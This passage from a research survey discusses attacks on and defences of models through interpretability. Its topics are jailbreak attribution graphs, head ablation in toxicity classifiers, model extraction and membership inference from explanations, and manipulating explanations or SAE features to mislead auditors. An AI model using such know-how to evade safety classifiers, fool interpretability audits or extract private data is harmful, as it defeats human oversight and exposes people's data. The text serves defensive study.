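Here M measures how well the model does the task, for example by how far the right answer leads its closest rival.

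In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used this method to look for weaknesses in GPT-2 Small. They gave it prompts such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", where the next letter should be O. When they patched in outputs from prompts with a different third word, three of the model's 144 heads had most of the effect. They then searched for third words the model would get wrong. Words beginning with A or S were heavily overrepresented among these, and one of the three heads pushed the model towards the letter Q. These words aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because changing the third word also changes the correct letter. The team didn't try to repair the head.

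Some researchers set a head's output to zero instead of copying it from another run. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that this can be misleading. If a head's output always lies between 4 and 6, for example, a zero is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and they may fail for that reason alone.

### Switching off heads in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) also attempted a repair. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label text as toxic or non-toxic. They used two datasets, Jigsaw (comments written by people) and ToxiGen (machine-generated statements about minority groups). They also studied Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, on ToxiGen. It was a poor match for Jigsaw because its categories of harm don't include comments that are merely rude. The paper's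 overview mentions six combinations of model and dataset, but its detailed results cover these five.

The attack replaced words with similar ones. In one example, changing one neutral word made a classifier accept an obvious insult. The attack succeeded on 33% of texts for RoBERTa on Jigsaw and on 61–69% for the other three BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga analyzed only the successful attacks, so accuracy on attacked text starts near zero.

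They then set each head's output to zero in turn and counted a head as vulnerable if this reduced the classifier's error on attacked text. The table shows the results of switching off the two most vulnerable heads. The last column gives the better result from two retraining methods, adversarial training and adding attacked texts to the training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean text, before and after | Accuracy on attacked text, before and after | Attacked text after retraining |
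|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 94.7% | 0.0%, 66.0% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 93.9% | 0.0%, 73.1% | 69.0% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 81.4% | 0.2%, 29.1% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 85.5% | 0.0%, 29.8% | 58.9% |

Switching off one head in Llama Guard 2 raised accuracy on attacked text from 3.3% to 40.6%, and switching off five raised it to 43.5%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure the effect on clean text for this model.

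### What the repair corrected

On Jigsaw, the most vulnerable head was also the most important one for clean text. Switching it off in RoBERTa lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3% on a test set that was half toxic. The loss in the table above is much smaller because only 7.9% of the comments used there were toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga concluded that the head detects toxic text. To test this, they varied the share of toxic texts and again switched off two heads. The results show the loss of accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means that accuracy improved.

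| Classifier | Gain on attacked text when 10% and 90% are toxic | Loss on clean text when 10% and 90% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.5, 7.3 | 0.9, 18.6 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 87.1, 9.9 | 1.7, 36.9 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 31.7, 15.5 | −0.6, 1.8 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 27.3, 38.4 | 2.4, −1.0 |

On Jigsaw, the gain falls almost linearly as the share of toxic text rises, and extending the line to 100% gives a gain of about zero for both classifiers. Switching off the heads therefore corrected most of the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but almost none of the toxic comments that it had made look harmless. It also made the classifiers miss more unaltered toxic comments, so the repair would help someone trying to get abuse past the filter.

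The same calculation for ToxiGen suggests that the repair recovered about 14% of the attacked toxic texts for BERT and 40% for RoBERTa, with little loss on clean text. So the results that look weakest in the first table are the more useful ones for moderation.

The repair also worked better for some demographic groups than for others. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy on attacked comments rose by 49.7 points for those about Black people and 57.5 points for those about white people. Accuracy rose by 90 to 100 points for some groups, but each of these figures is based on fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 points for those about Native Americans.

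These differences show that the repair helped some groups more than others. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret them as unequal vulnerability to attack, but every group started near zero because the analysis included only successful attacks. On Jigsaw, the differences may partly reflect how many of each group's attacked comments were toxic, since the repair hardly helped with toxic comments.

### Whether the weakness moves elsewhere

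To check that the heads weren't specific to particular texts, Furniturewala and Zubiaga identified them on half of the attacked texts and switched them off for the other half. The results differed by less than one percentage point. However, all of these attacks targeted the original classifiers, and the paper reports no new attack on the repaired ones.

Suppose a classifier flags a comment when the outputs of two heads, A and B, add up to more than zero. For one insult, A outputs 3 and B outputs 1. An attacker can reword the insult to lower A's output by 5 or B's by 2, but not both.

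| Heads in use | Original insult | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 (flagged) | −1 (missed) | 2 (flagged) |
| B only | 1 (flagged) | 1 (flagged) | −1 (missed) |

Switching off A stops the known attack but allows the attack on B that A had prevented. A test on stored attacks would show a complete repair, even though an attacker who tried again would still succeed.

Removing one part of a language model may also change how other parts behave. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes. This compensation was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than made up for the loss. A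 head can therefore look unimportant in a patching experiment because others compensate for its removal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of this field, warn that a team might report removing a harmful mechanism when a backup had taken over.

Even when a method correctly locates the part of a model that an attack exploits, that part may be the wrong place for a repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates where a model stores a fact, and found that the layer identified this way was not a good guide to which layer to edit when changing the fact.

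### Comparing attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features influenced each other on one prompt. Researchers usually start by replacing the model's neurons with more readable features, similar to those of an SAE. Each active feature becomes a node, and an edge connects one feature to another that it affects. The edge's weight is the first feature's activation multiplied by how strongly it affects the second. If the first feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.25 to the second feature's input, the weight is 0.5. Barez and colleagues caution that the replacement only approximates the model, so the graph may miss part of the computation.

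*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares internal attribution graphs for harmless prompts with those for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. The abstract refers to several models, but the experiments used only Llama-2-7B-chat. Four of the 30 jailbreaks in the main experiment succeeded.

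The team measured how much the two graphs differed overall, how many features the attack weakened, how many it added, and how much it changed the paths between features. In the last measure, called path rerouting, a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If the attack lowers the second weight to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05, a relative change of 0.75. The rerouting score is the average relative change for the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph.

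Only rerouting had a statistically significant correlation with success (0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). The correlations for the other measures ranged from −0.13 to 0.21. Among 11 prompts that moved from a harmless subject to a harmful request, the four successful ones scored at least 0.88 and the seven failures at most 0.67. A cut-off of 0.8 separates the two groups, but Wagle and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, and they note that the sample is small.

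All 30 prompts were attacks, so the experiment tested whether rerouting predicts an attack's success, not whether it distinguishes attacks from ordinary prompts. The two prompts in each pair also asked for different things, so a harmless change of subject might also produce a high score. When the team tried 500 more pairs on unrelated subjects, 42 attacks succeeded, but every pair had a rerouting score of zero because its two graphs had no paths in common for the measure to compare.

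Wagle and colleagues also tried to restore the model's refusals by switching off the three features that each of the four successful attacks had strengthened most, but this failed for all four. One possible reason is that the attacks work through many features, since the three accounted for only about 15% of the activation that the attacks had added. Another is that a strongly active feature may have little effect on the answer.

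Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested effects on the answer more directly. They studied more than 150 variants of an attack prompt that leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. They grouped neurons that played similar roles in the attribution graphs and changed the activity of one group at a time. Without any change, 28% of the model's answers to the basic prompt were harmful. Switching off one group lowered this to 12%, and switching off another lowered it to 0%.

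The group whose removal stopped the attack completely seems to be responsible for following instructions in general, so removing it might make the model less useful without correcting any specific flaw. Across the variants, the group contributed more to the output when the attack succeeded less often (a correlation of −0.41). This correlation would make the group look like a safeguard, and only switching it off revealed that the attack depended on it.

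### Making adversarial training cheaper

Attribution can still help a defender who doesn't know where the weakness is. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to speed up latent adversarial training, in which attacks alter a model's internal values instead of its input text. With the usual eight search steps, finding these attacks takes about two-thirds of the computation.

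He and colleagues ran the search on a smaller copy of the model that left out the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then adding up the absolute values over a set of training examples. During training, they applied the changes found on this copy to the full model. They also froze the original model and trained only a small added correction, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model.

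The table gives results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose which tokens to append to the text.

| Model | Attack success with no defence | After full latent adversarial training | After the cheaper version | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
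| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving was 29.6%, but attacks succeeded two to eight times as often as after full training. The smaller copy was not the main reason, at least for Pythia, where using the small correction with an unpruned copy already raised attack success from 14% to 26%. Removing 25% of the neurons raised it to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%.

The choice of neurons made a large difference. When He and colleagues removed a random 25% of neurons instead, attacks on the defended Pythia model succeeded 95% of the time. This comparison, a kind of control that several earlier experiments lacked, shows that the attribution scores carried useful information. It doesn't show that the high-scoring neurons are weaknesses, because the scores come from ordinary training examples. The method only needs a copy on which the search finds much the same attacks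 as on the full model.

Unlike the toxicity study, this one ran its final attacks on the defended model. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20. He and colleagues prove that protecting one token isn't enough in general, because attention can carry an attack's effects from unprotected tokens.

### Reading the parts that an attack leaves intact

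A defender could also look for parts of the model that keep working during an attack. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compares harmful requests that a model refused with attacked versions of the same requests that it answered. This is better than comparing unrelated prompts, because the underlying request stays the same. About 10,000 attacks yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

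The successful attacks suppressed some heads in the early layers, but heads in the middle layers still responded to the harmful content, some more strongly than before. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses these signals without further training, and it performed competitively on standard safety tests. They say that suppressing the early heads is enough for an attack to succeed, but may not be the only way. Which heads count as reliable depends on the attacks in the sample, so a new attack might suppress those heads as well.

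Researchers have also used knowledge of where a safeguard is located in a model to weaken that safeguard. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest testing systems, before release, against attackers who have full knowledge of the safeguards.

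## Published explanations: what they give an attacker

An attacker with full access to a model can compute explanations of it on their own, but one who sees only a service's answers may learn much more if each answer comes with an explanation. This attacker may want a copy of the model, to search for adversarial examples in private, or information about the people whose data the model has processed.

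A linear model's score is a weighted sum of d features plus a constant. An outsider who sees only exact scores needs d + 1 queries to copy the model. Setting every feature to zero gives the constant, and setting one feature at a time to 1 gives each weight. If the service also returns the gradient, one query is enough, because the gradient is the list of weights and the score then gives the constant. For a linear model that classifies 784-pixel digit images, this reduces the number of queries from 785 to one.

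### Copying a two-layer network

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove that gradients give a similar advantage for networks with one hidden layer of h ReLUs:

f(x) = w₁ · max(⟨a₁, x⟩, 0) + … + wₕ · max(⟨aₕ, x⟩, 0)

Here the vector aᵢ contains the input weights of unit i, and wᵢ is its output weight. The proof assumes that each aᵢ has length 1, that no two lie along the same line, and that they are linearly independent, so none is a linear combination of the others. The first two assumptions only affect how one writes the network down. The third restricts which networks the proof covers, since it can't hold if there are more hidden units than input features.

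The attack works because the gradient stays the same until a unit switches on or off. Suppose the network computes 2 · max(x₁, 0) + 3 · max(x₂, 0). The gradient is (2, 3) at the point (1, 1) and (0, 3) at (−1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is the first unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight. The attacker looks for such changes along a random line, halving the interval until two nearby points have only one change between them. The attacker repeats this for each unit. A change of (2, 0) could mean that a unit with gradient (2, 0) switched on or that one with gradient (−2, 0) switched off, so the attacker uses the network's scores to tell which happened.

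An attacker who can query a model's gradients can, with high probability, recover a network that computes exactly the same function. The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on d, the number of input features. Without gradients, the attacker needs at least on the order of d × h queries, because the network has dh + h weights and each query returns only a single score.

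The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, so Milli and colleagues tested some by training a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the copy needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger networks on CIFAR-10, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the team used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, so an attacker who guesses the wrong design may gain less.

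Smoothing the gradients made almost no difference to the attack. But a saliency map that shows only absolute values, like those of Simonyan and colleagues, would give an attacker less information than the attacker had in these experiments.

### Six uses for an explanation

The survey *SoK* reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, with a cut-off in August 2026. It identifies six roles that an explanation can play:

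| Role | What the attacker gets | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient oracle | Gradients that would otherwise take many queries to estimate | A copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million |
| Boundary localisation | An input just across the decision boundary | A copy of an income classifier agreed with the original for about 93% of people after 1,000 queries |
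| Query guidance | The features worth changing in the next query | 100 queries produced a close copy of a simple breast-cancer classifier |
| Surrogate supervision | A second output for the copy to match | Matching explanations as well as predictions made a copy 9.25 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10, but only 1.25 points on MNIST |
| Membership statistic | A number that tends to differ between training records and other records | Counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77% on recordings of brain activity |
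| Inverse representation | Information about the input itself | Exact Shapley values from a linear regression model revealed the input without error |

The Shapley result follows from simple arithmetic. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the feature's value minus its average. If the weight is 2 and the average is 10, a Shapley value of 6 means the feature's value was 13. Someone who knows the weights and averages can therefore work out a customer's private data from a leaked explanation, even if the model was never trained on that customer's data.

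With other models, the reconstruction is approximate but can still be revealing. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes earlier attacks that reconstructed faces from explanations or inferred people's race and gender. According to *SoK*, such inferences can work even if the model never receives the sensitive attribute, because other features correlate with it.

### Copying a model from counterfactuals

An attacker who sees a model's prediction learns which side of the decision boundary the input is on. A counterfactual explanation also gives them a nearby point on the other side. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies of small neural networks on the queried inputs and their counterfactuals. With 1,000 queries, the copies matched the originals' predictions for 94–95% of people in census data, 92–94% in records of criminal defendants and 98–99%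 in credit-card data.

These results assume that the attacker knows what typical applicants look like. When the attacker had to make up applicants at random, agreement on the census data fell to 84–86%, which is not much better than giving the same answer every time. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that this beats the 81% reached by a copy trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals, but that copy is a poor baseline. It predicted people's actual incomes with only 76% accuracy, about what one would get by predicting a low income for everyone, so it had probably learned almost nothing.

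Counterfactuals can reveal even more about some simpler models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows how to make exact copies of decision trees and combinations of trees if the service always returns the best possible counterfactual.

Aïvodji and colleagues note that copying a model is often a first step towards finding adversarial examples, but neither they nor Milli and colleagues attacked their copies. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so a close copy should help an attacker, but these experiments don't show by how much.

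### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular person's record. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) infers whether a person's record was in the training data from one explanation of that record. The distance from a record to its counterfactual estimates how robust the model is on that record, and models are often more robust on the records they were trained on. The attacker first collects explanations for a few dozen records whose membership they already know, to choose a cut-off distance. Then they request an explanation for the target's record and treat a distance above the cut-off as a sign of membership.

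The table shows how often the attack was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Growing Spheres finds counterfactuals by sampling ever larger regions around the input.

| Training data | Wachter's search | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Hospital records | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Places people visited | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Census records | 49.1% | 49.2% |

The attack failed on the census data, where the model did about as well on new records as on its training records. A developer who reduces overfitting may therefore be able to prevent this attack without giving up explanations.

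Even a 95% success rate gives an attacker many false positives if few of the candidates were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in it, the attack would correctly identify about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 495 others. Hamdache and colleagues don't report how many members the attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate, which *SoK* recommends measuring.

### When withholding explanations helps

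A service that stops publishing explanations takes away only the information that attackers can't get in another way. *SoK* therefore separates explanations that the service releases from those that an attacker derives from its predictions. It defines the leak caused by an explanation as a difference:

leak = attack success with the explanation − attack success without it

The attacker's other knowledge and number of queries must be the same with and without explanations. Many studies also change the attack method when they add explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed.

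For the linear model with 784 features, withholding the gradient protects the weights if the service allows only 100 queries, but not if an attacker can request 785 exact scores. The number of queries also matters for membership inference. Hamdache and colleagues cite an earlier attack that estimated the distance to the boundary from predictions alone, but needed about 2,500 queries per person to work well. Withholding counterfactuals would therefore make membership inference slower and easier to notice, but would not rule it out.

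Attackers can also compute attributions themselves. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that SHAP values could help an attacker choose which features to use when poisoning a malware classifier's training data. The attack didn't require the classifier's vendor to publish any explanations.

Withholding explanations from the public also doesn't secure reports already sent to customers. Someone may steal or share these reports, so the service has to protect them like other personal data.

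### Hidden links in a graph

An explanation can also reveal information that would be hard to extract even from a model's weights. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (Olatunji, Funke and colleagues, 2022) considers a service that trains a graph neural network on a private network, such as friendships between people whose profiles are public. For each node, the service returns an explanation that scores every feature, but it returns no edges. The attacker guesses that nodes with similar explanations are linked.

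The next table gives results for Cora. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Faithfulness is how often the prediction stays the same when noise replaces the features that the explanation leaves out. Zorro searches for a small set of features with high faithfulness, and GraphLIME is a version of LIME for graphs.

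| Explanation | AUC using explanations alone | AUC using node features and labels too | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.23 |
| Zorro | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.89 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.537 | 0.762 | 0.74 |
| GraphLIME | 0.505 | 0.730 | 0.19 |

Without explanations, comparing the nodes' own features gave an AUC of 0.799. An attack that used the model's weights as well as the features and labels reached 0.856. Attacks that used gradients did better than both because the service computes gradients on the private graph, so they depend on its links. Withholding gradients would therefore deprive the attacker of useful information, but withholding GNNExplainer's scores would achieve little, since the attack did no better with them than by comparing features.

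However, GNNExplainer seems safe here mainly because its explanations are uninformative. Its scores have an entropy of 7.27, the maximum possible for 1,433 features, so it rated almost every word as equally important. Gradients leaked the most and had low faithfulness, so an explanation that leaks more isn't necessarily more useful. The faithfulness test may be unfair to gradients, though, because it treats the scores as masks that keep or remove features.

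The AUC also makes the attack look more precise than it would be in practice, because Olatunji and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. In Cora, about one pair in 675 is linked, so wrongly flagging 1% of the unlinked pairs would produce nearly seven false links for every real one.

### Noise and its cost

Olatunji and colleagues also tried to protect Zorro's explanations by randomly adding and removing features. With the most noise, the attack's AUC fell to 0.56, while faithfulness fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. But the entropy of the explanations rose from 1.83 to 5.91, which corresponds to going from about six words to about 370, far too many for a person to make sense of.

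The privacy guarantee may also not apply to the paper's experiment, which doesn't seem to have used the formula as written. Under that formula, the strongest setting should keep only half of the originally selected features, but about 75% were kept. A later attack, *ReconXF* (2025), recovered links from explanations even when the service had added noise to the node features and labels, so protecting that data isn't enough if the explanations stay public.

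Noise has worked better in some other cases. *SoK* reports that the defences in *DeepLeak*, which include clipping and masking explanations, reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But another defence, which made small changes to explanations to stop attackers from copying the model, changed the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. A defence has to remove the information that an attack uses, and changing how an explanation looks may not do this.

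Another option is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much a model can reveal about any one training record. Explanations computed only from such a model have the same guarantee. Differential privacy doesn't protect a new applicant's data or stop anyone from copying the model, and *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that it can make both predictions and explanations worse.

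### Who should get which explanation

Many services can't simply stop giving explanations. Hamdache and colleagues note that US rules on refused credit and EU rules on some high-risk AI systems require reasons for certain decisions. People also need to know why a decision was made in order to contest it, such as a decision by the bank model that favoured applicants with pets.

Vadillo and colleagues point out that people want explanations for different purposes. A loan applicant wants to understand one decision, while an analyst looking for bias needs to compare many. The bank could therefore explain only real applications, and only to the applicants themselves. An attacker would then find it much harder to request hundreds of explanations for invented people, or one for somebody else's record. This restriction would work less well for an online service that anyone can query because, as Aïvodji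 and colleagues warn, an attacker can spread queries across several accounts and make them look ordinary.

Auditors could get fuller access than the public, including gradients and as many counterfactuals as they need. *SoK* mentions role-based access as one possible control. This seems better than giving everyone the same weakened explanations, because auditors would keep the most informative ones. But the public would have to trust the auditors' conclusions, and attackers would have a reason to steal the auditors' files.

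Aïvodji and colleagues found that copies of a model became more accurate when the service returned several different counterfactuals for each person. If the bank returned fewer to make copying harder, an applicant who can't earn £15,000 more might not learn that paying off a loan would also help.

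## Audits: explanations that change while the prediction does not

An auditor with full access to the bank's loan model can compute as many explanations as they like. Suppose the explanation for one rejection gives salary as the main reason. When the auditor changes the salary by £1, the model still rejects the application, but the explanation now gives the number of pets as the main reason. It is hard to know what to report. The methods for detecting tampered inputs were mainly for detecting attacks that changed a prediction, and here the prediction is the same.

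In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that two similar images with the same predicted label can get very different explanations. They argue that an explanation can be fragile where the prediction is not, and that the large number of input dimensions at least partly causes fragility in both explanations and predictions.

### Slope and height

A gradient measures how steeply a model's output rises or falls, so it can change completely while the output stays almost the same. Suppose a model with one feature x computes the score 0.8 + 0.001 · sin(1000x), with the angle in radians. The gradient of this score is cos(1000x).

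| x | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 0.00157 | 0.801 | 0 |
| 0.00314 | 0.800 | −1 |

At x = 0, a gradient explanation would show that raising the feature raises the score. At x = 0.00314, it would show the opposite, although the score never moves by more than 0.001. The slope can reverse over such a short distance because the curve bends sharply.

A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input. The earlier model with 10,000 small weights therefore has a perfectly stable explanation, but it is still easy to attack. A stable explanation is thus no evidence that the prediction is hard to change.

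Someone can even choose what a deep network's new explanation will look like. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely noticeable changes to a picture of a dog that gave it the saliency map of a picture of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 ImageNet pictures each. Every picture kept its predicted class, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

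They explain this with a bound on how far a gradient map can move:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

- p and p₀ are two nearby inputs for which the network gives the same output.
- h is the gradient, scaled to length 1.
- d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface of inputs that share this output.
- λ is the sharpest curvature of that surface near p.
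- β sets how abruptly the network's units bend, and C depends on the network's weights.

The bound applies to networks with softplus units, which are rounded versions of ReLUs. A softplus resembles a ReLU more closely as β increases. A ReLU's sharp corner corresponds to an infinite β, so the bound sets no limit for ReLU networks. The path along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so two images that look identical may be far apart by this measure. Since this is an upper bound, sharp curvature allows a large change in the explanation but doesn't guarantee one.

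### Smoothing the explanation

As a remedy, the bound suggests computing explanations on a copy of the network with a small β and using the original for predictions. For example, a ReLU network can output the larger of two features by computing x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The table shows its gradient at two inputs where its output is 1.

| Units used for the explanation | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) |
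|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

With ReLUs, all the importance jumps from one feature to the other. With β = 1, the explanation hardly moves.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well, and that smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The smoothed explanations were also much harder to manipulate for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but typically needs 10 to 50 times as much computation.

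Smoothing makes an explanation less faithful to the original network. At (1, 0.99), the network responds only to the first feature, but the smoothed explanation gives both features equal credit. Equal credit is wrong for a change of 0.001 but reasonable for a change of 0.1, so an auditor should decide which size of change matters before smoothing an explanation.

### Images: attacks and plain noise

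Dombrowski and colleagues needed the network's weights, but Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) showed in *EXIAA* that an attacker who sees only predictions and explanations can also change the explanations. They tested three attribution methods on ImageNet with two networks, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They measured the change by adding up the differences at every pixel and dividing by the size of the original explanation, so the result can exceed 100%.

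The table compares the attack with random noise at matching settings, using the weakest strength tested. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks.

| Network and explanation | Change in the explanation (attack, noise) | Change in confidence, in percentage points (attack, noise) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency map | 56.4%, 45.7% | 1.47, 0.62 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0%, 41.9% | 1.45, 0.62 |
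| ViT-B16, saliency map | 57.7%, 30.3% | 0.93, 0.29 |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6%, 41.1% | 1.44, 0.29 |

The noise results are more worrying for an auditor than the attack results. Faint noise that wasn't designed to change the explanations still changed them by 30–46%. Stronger noise changed them more than the attack did, with about the same effect on the model's confidence. It changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanations by 58.1% on ResNet-18 and 99.3% on ViT-B16, though it may also have been easier to see than the attack. The experiment is better evidence that these explanations are unstable in general than that this attack is especially effective.

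Many small differences across an image can add up to 50% on this measure even if the map still highlights the same object, so the percentages don't measure how often a person would read the explanation differently.

### Graphs: a new explanation may be correct

Changes in an explanation are easier to see when it is a list of edges. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social network whose graph neural network (GNN) flags a user as malicious. A sensible explanation would point to the user's links with other malicious accounts. If an attacker adds links to ordinary users, the GNN may still flag the account, but the explanation may now point to the ordinary users and cast suspicion on them.

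The study tested three explainers on six datasets. The attack had to preserve the prediction and the graph's overall structure, and it couldn't delete any edge in the original explanation. The table shows the share of the original explanation's edges that were missing from the new explanation after the attack, for a set of molecules (MUTAG) and a large network of products. GSAT is an explainer that learns which edges to keep by adding randomness to the others.

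| Explainer | MUTAG (attack, random changes) | OGBN-Products (attack, random changes) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 64.8%, 34.6% | 42.2%, 21.1% |
| PGExplainer | 64.8%, 44.7% | 36.1%, 7.7% |
| GSAT | 69.9%, 26.1% | 31.9%, 11.9% |

On MUTAG, changing two edges in a graph was enough to change the explanation without changing the prediction. The attacker knew what quantity the explainer minimises and which edges it had returned, but not how it worked internally. When the attacker had to guess the quantity, the attack still displaced 42.5–49% of the explanation's edges. Restricting access to the explainer therefore gives only limited protection.

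In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) used seven artificial datasets with known correct explanations, so they could measure whether explanations got worse, not just whether they changed. Their attack, GXAttack, has full access to the graph neural network and the explainer. It changed three to seven edges on average and altered the predicted label of at most 0.2% of nodes. The accuracy of PGExplainer's explanations, measured as their overlap with the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.088 and 0.267. The same changes also made other explainers less accurate. On one dataset, GNNExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.397.

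Randomly changing 15 edges across the graph lowered accuracy by at most 0.038, so random changes don't explain GXAttack's effect. Although the predicted labels stayed the same, GXAttack changed the predicted probabilities by 0.09–0.16 on average, far more than the 0.001 that Dombrowski and colleagues report for the outputs of image networks.

A changed explanation can be the right one. The theory paper in the earlier example has links to papers scoring 0.6 and 0.4, so a one-link explanation should contain the link to the 0.6 paper. If someone adds a link to a paper scoring 0.9, the prediction is still "theory", but the new link is now the strongest evidence for it, so a faithful explainer should return that link instead. Li, Geisler and colleagues assume that small changes which preserve the prediction probably also preserve the basis for it, and they call this a hypothesis. The assumption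 becomes less safe as the shift in probability grows.

Their results also show that tracking only the similarity between old and new explanations can mislead an auditor. On the smallest dataset, random changes lowered that similarity to 0.80 but reduced accuracy only slightly. GXAttack reduced accuracy almost five times as much but left the similarity at 0.92, so the auditor would have flagged the random changes instead of the attack.

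### Language models: which features provably remain

Auditors of language models may read features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a saliency map. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay the same when the wording changes. They tested five families of open models, using SAEs, which reproduce a model's activations, and transcoders, which reproduce the output of its neuron layers. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the leading features from ones about a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through.

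They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. If 10 of the 20 stay, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average score across layers was 0.37 for GPT-2's SAEs, or about 11 of the 20 features staying, and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's, or about 17 or 18. When they rephrased whole sentences, the scores fell to 0.13 for GPT-2 and 0.54 for Gemma 2 2B.

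Such tests can show that features disappear, but not that any feature always remains, because an untried paraphrase might remove it. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier, a program that proves statements about every point in a region. For the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2, the verifier could prove retention for only two or three of the top 20 features.

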